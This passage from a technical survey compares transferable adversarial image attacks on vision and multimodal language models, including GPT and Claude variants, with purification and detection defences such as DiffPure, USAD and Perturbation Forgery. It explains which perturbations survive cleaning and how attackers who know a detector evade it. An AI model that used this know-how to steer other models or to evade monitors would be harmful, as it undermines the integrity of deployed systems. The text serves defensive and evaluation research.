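| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
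| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

Removing the averaging over crops lowered success by 11 points on GPT-6 Astra and by 14 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Removing the similar photos as well brought the losses to 19 and 26 points. Both techniques seem to help, but it is hard to attribute their effects to meaning alone, because the similar photos also replace M-Attack's unstable crops of the target. At a perturbation budget of four levels, every attack Zhao and colleagues tested remained weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

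Later work moves further from the idea that matching the target's overall meaning is enough. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks overfit because they rely too heavily on the surrogate's final layer, where the network summarises what an image shows. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of photos. That is 21.5 points above the strongest earlier attack in its comparison, but the gain was only 7.3 points on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

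## Are coherent perturbations harder for machines to detect or remove?

Software can check an image for things that people don't see, so an attack that people accept may still fail against a machine. The attack's success depends on what the software checks. An adversarial detector flags an input when the classifier's internal features, or the scores of a generative model, are unusual. Purification passes the image through a denoiser or generative model before classification, which should make the image closer to natural ones. A forensic detector checks for traces of a generative model, whether or not the image was meant as an attack.

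These cues lead to different predictions:

| Response | Cue | Noise added to pixels | Coherent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the input as adversarial | Unusual features or scores | Should stand out | Should stand out less, because it resembles ordinary variation |
| Purify the input | Distance from natural images | Should mostly disappear | Should mostly survive |
| Recognise a generated image | Traces of a decoder | Leaves none | Leaves some whenever a decoder redraws the photo |

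### How diffusion purification works

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the attacked image, as in diffusion training, but stop at an early noise level t.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from t back to zero.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

If the attacked image is x + δ, the noisy version is

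xₜ = √aₜ · x + √aₜ · δ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

*LightPure* (2024) reports that 7.5% to 15% of the full number of noise steps is enough for purification. If aₜ = 0.9 at that point and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 42 brightness levels relative to the image, over five times a perturbation budget of eight levels. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the perturbation as submerged in the noise, but warns that some of it may remain if the noise is too weak.

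The usual justification, as *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) summarises it, is that noise reduces the KL divergence between clean and attacked images. KL divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. For a single photo, the divergence after adding noise is

aₜ‖δ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. This depends only on size, so the noise treats speckle and a colour shift of the same length alike. It also leaves a good deal of the perturbation behind. For speckle of eight levels on a photo with 150,528 values, the formula gives about 2,700, so anyone who knew the pattern could still find it easily.

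The denoiser therefore has to do the selecting. A simple linear denoiser shows how. Suppose a certain pattern, such as broad shading or fine speckle, varies between natural photos with variance S, and the added noise contributes variance N to it. The best linear estimate of the clean image multiplies that pattern by S / (S + N). The perturbation's share of the pattern shrinks by the same factor. Random noise has the same N for every pattern, but natural photos vary far more in broad patterns than in fine ones. With invented values:

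| Pattern | S | N | Share of the perturbation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shading or colour | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Medium-scale texture | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Fine speckle | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |

A diffusion model is much more flexible than this filter and can restore sharp edges or fur where they fit the scene, but it still tends to return whatever is plausible in a natural photo. If an attacker has turned a cream wall green, the model will probably leave it green, because green walls are common.

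Stronger noise could erase the green, but it would also erase the colours of walls in genuine photos. *NADD* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which too much noise removes the overall content of the image and the classifier then makes more errors on the purified result.

### The Latent Transfer Attack under five defences

Shaar and colleagues tested their attack, LTA, which changes an image's latent code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, against five defences. Three of them clean the image: HGD, a denoiser trained to restore the classifier's features; NRP, a purifier trained without labels; and DiffPure, described above. Randomised smoothing combines the classifier's answers on many noisy copies, and adversarial training teaches the classifier to resist attacks. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

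| Attack | No defence | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 89.9% | 91.3% | 77.3% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| P2FA (pixels) | 83.4% | 67.5% | 52.8% | 21.9% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| GI-FGSM (pixels) | 52.2% | 25.2% | 37.7% | 15.9% | 29.1% | 40.9% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 51.1% | 38.5% | 47.0% | 35.5% | 40.6% | 46.5% |

Under DiffPure, LTA and DiffAttack keep about 70% of their undefended success rates, while P2FA and GI-FGSM keep 26% and 30%. DiffAttack and GI-FGSM are the most useful pair to compare because they succeed about equally often without a defence. DiffAttack succeeds more often under all five defences, and more than twice as often under DiffPure. Its success rate under DiffPure is also about twice GI-FGSM's when the surrogate is ResNet-152, and more than twice when it is VGG-16.

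The gain of "up to +34.3 points" that Shaar and colleagues report under purification is an average over all five defences with VGG-16 as the surrogate. LTA succeeded 87.5% of the time in that setting, and DiffAttack, the next best, 53.2%. LTA already led DiffAttack by 32.7 points without any defence, so the defences hardly changed the gap between these two generative attacks. They mainly weakened the pixel attacks. ILPD, the best pixel attack with this surrogate, fell from 79.3% to an average of 42.0%.

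The results are harder to interpret because the attacks change images by different amounts. LTA's changes are larger than those of the pixel attacks, so more may remain after purification whatever their shape, and DiffAttack's are somewhat larger than GI-FGSM's. The tests with defenses also lack a baseline error rate for clean images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the seven other attacks all succeeded between 40.9% and 46.5% of the time against adversarial training, which suggests that many of those errors would have happened without an attack. Purification also causes errors of its own, so the share of successes that a weak attack seems to keep is probably too high.

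### SGHA-Attack under compression and purification

*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) steers vision-language models towards a chosen description with changes of at most eight levels per pixel. The attack first generates pictures from the description and picks the five that match it best. It then changes the photo until CLIP's features for it, at several layers of the network, resemble those of the five pictures. Although the target has meaning, the attack does not require the perturbation to fit the scene.

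They tested four defences on six open models. Bit reduction leaves only 16 brightness levels per colour, JPEG is ordinary photo compression, ComDefend is a compression network, and DiffPure is the diffusion purifier. The percentages below show how often the models gave the target description. They are averages over the six models, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | No defence | Bit reduction | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure | Share kept under DiffPure |
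|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHA-Attack | 91% | 71% | 35% | 25% | 16% | 18% |
| COA (pixels) | 61% | 43% | 18% | 13% | 11% | 18% |
| MF-ii (pixels) | 66% | 38% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| AdvDiffVLM (diffusion) | 30% | 14% | 11% | 6% | 10% | 33% |

SGHA-Attack has the highest success rate under every defence. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the target's meaning, which they say survives the cleaning, and attribute COA's losses to high-frequency noise. The averages only partly support this explanation. SGHA-Attack keeps a larger share of its undefended success rate than COA does under bit reduction and JPEG, but the same share under DiffPure, so its lead under DiffPure mostly reflects its higher success rate before any defence was applied.

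AdvDiffVLM, the only attack in the table that redraws the image, keeps the largest share under DiffPure, as expected from the argument about plausible changes. But it keeps the smallest share under bit reduction, 46% compared with 57% to 78% for the pixel attacks, so a change made by a generative model may survive one kind of processing and not another. AdvDiffVLM's images also differ more from the originals than SGHA-Attack's do, with an SSIM of 0.69 compared with 0.89.

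### USAD, a detector for batches of images

A service can monitor its inputs for signs of an attack instead of cleaning every image. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It checks for two differences in the features that the classifier computes just before its final output.

One is how widely the features spread. If k(a, b) is the similarity of two images' features, with k(a, a) = 1, the spread of a set is

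V = 1 − average of k(a, b) over all pairs of different images

In an invented example, pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs in the incoming batch have 0.3, so the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The test statistic is the squared difference between them, 0.09. Earlier detectors mostly compared the average position of the features, which can stay the same while the spread changes.

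The other difference is how stable the features are under noise. USAD adds random noise to each image several times and records how the features vary together. Attacked images often lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so their features should respond differently from those of clean images.

USAD combines the two measures into one score. To decide whether the score is high, it pools the clean and incoming images and randomly splits them into two groups many times, recalculating the score each time. It raises an alarm if the original score exceeds 95% of the scores from these random splits. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, or about 50 a day for a service that checks 1,000 clean batches daily.

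Against PGD, a standard iterative pixel attack, with a budget of four levels on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images. The best earlier method flagged 75.2%. Mixing in clean images makes detection harder:

| Clean images in a batch of 50 | Batches that USAD flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | 100% |
| 60% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 35.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Zhou, Tian and colleagues tested many attacks, but the ones they name are all norm-bounded, and none uses a GAN or diffusion model. They expect a detectable signal because, they argue, attacked images leave the region of natural images and sit near a decision boundary. This reasoning applies less clearly to coherent changes, since an edited image could look like an ordinary photo and lie well past the boundary.

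USAD might also flag such images for the wrong reason. It tests whether two sets of images differ, and the researchers acknowledge that harmless differences can trigger it too. If an attack redraws every photo with Stable Diffusion, the redrawing alone might change the features enough to be detected. Testing this would require comparing attacked images with harmless reconstructions from the same model.

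### Detectors tested on GAN and diffusion attacks

Few studies test adversarial detectors directly on generative attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several detectors on three attacks that train a network to output a perturbation (CDA, TTP and M3D) and two that use diffusion models (DiffAttack and Diff-PGD). It measured AUC, on which random guessing scores 50%.

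| Detector | Designed for | PGD | Three GAN-based attacks | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSAD | Adversarial images | 99.9% | 70–97% | 47% | 15% |
| SPAD | Adversarial faces | 98.5% | 90–94% | 89% | 89% |
| CNN-Detection | Generated images | – | 67–71% | 40% | 53% |
| Universal-Detector | Generated images | – | 79–83% | 92% | 55% |
| DIRE | Generated images | – | 90–91% | 91% | 91% |
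| Perturbation Forgery | Adversarial images | 99.1% | 94–99% | 92% | 92% |

EPSAD uses a diffusion model to measure how natural an image is. It scores nearly perfectly on pixel attacks but only 15% on Diff-PGD, which is far worse than guessing. It usually ranked the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean photo, probably because a diffusion model helped make the attacked image. This is the clearest evidence that closeness to natural images can hide an attack from a machine.

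Detectors can still find these attacks using other cues. Perturbation Forgery, a method by Wang, Li and colleagues, starts with the noise from the single gradient-sign step and randomly varies its statistics. It keeps the noise only at edges and fine detail in prominent parts of the photo, adds it to clean images, and trains a network to tell the altered images from unaltered ones. When the researchers stopped restricting the noise to edges, AUC on DiffAttack fell from 92% to 52%. On CDA, whose noise covers the whole image, AUC stayed at 99%.

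That result also complicates the contrast between fine noise and broad coherent changes. The researchers describe generative attacks as strongest in fine detail and prominent areas, whereas LTA's changes are mostly broad. A perturbation can follow the objects in a scene and still contain fine detail that a detector can use.

None of the five attacks is designed to add a new object or recolour a surface. The face tests come closer, because AdvMakeup and AMT-GAN alter a face's makeup. Perturbation Forgery reached 98% and 92% on these two attacks, while two detectors built for forged faces reached 53% to 88%. So a change that people can name is not necessarily hard for a machine to detect. A stricter test would include faces with harmless makeup from the same generators, to check whether the detector responds to the attack or to the makeup.

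### Traces of the decoder

An attack that regenerates a photo also changes parts the attacker wasn't targeting. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) used such changes to build a forensic detector in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*. They passed 179,257 real photos through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without denoising, and trained a network to distinguish the photos from their reconstructions. The network could also recognise fully generated images, because those pass through a decoder as well.

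Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, isolated the effect on an existing detector. The detector labelled 1% of untouched photos as fake, but 91% of real photos that had only gone through the autoencoder. It labelled as fake 10% of images edited by a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, even though part of each image was generated.

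They explain the trace with a standard identity:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The variation between photos consists of a part that can be predicted from the code z and a part that cannot. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs roughly the average photo for each code, so it reproduces only the predictable part. Random camera noise is too detailed to fit in the code, so it disappears from the output. In the unedited areas of altered photos, the autoencoder accounted for 97.3% of the change in the frequency spectrum, and the denoiser added only 1.6%.

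A coherent attack that passes a photo through Stable Diffusion's decoder should therefore leave this trace even if the visible edit looks perfect. Ordinary pixel noise doesn't have this weakness, and neither do simple colour attacks such as SemAdv, which adjust the pixels without a decoder.

Not every forensic detector finds the trace. Universal-Detector reached 92% on DiffAttack, but CNN-Detection reached 40%. Sundara Rajan and colleagues found that a leading detector could classify the same image differently when it was saved at another resolution, because the real and generated images used to train the detector had differed in size.

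A decoder trace is not evidence of an attack, either, because the detector flagged 91% of the reconstructed photos and those photos were harmless. If a service expects only unedited camera photos, a decoder trace is a good reason to look more closely. On a website where people routinely post AI-edited pictures, flagging every image with a decoder trace would mostly flag ordinary users.

### Attackers who know the detector

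All these results depend on whether the attacker takes the detector into account. When Zhou, Tian and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of USAD, the detector flagged 81.8% of ten-image batches, down from nearly all, and 99.8% of twenty-image batches. Its two component measures did much worse alone, with the measure of spread falling from 100% to 18.6% on ten-image batches. Perturbation Forgery's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 90% to 92% against five pixel attacks that also targeted the detector.

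Some forensic detectors are far more fragile. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that attackers who knew the detector could reduce accuracy to nearly 0% for three detectors that rely on reconstruction error, including DIRE. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found a similar weakness in detectors that need no training. DIRE's 91% on diffusion attacks therefore applies only to attackers who don't try to evade it. On a related problem, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, found that detectors partly learn shortcuts from their training images, and that retraining on hard cases improves their accuracy on new generators.

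The tests of USAD and Perturbation Forgery against informed attackers used only norm-bounded attacks, so it is still unknown how well either detector would detect a coherent attack designed to evade it.
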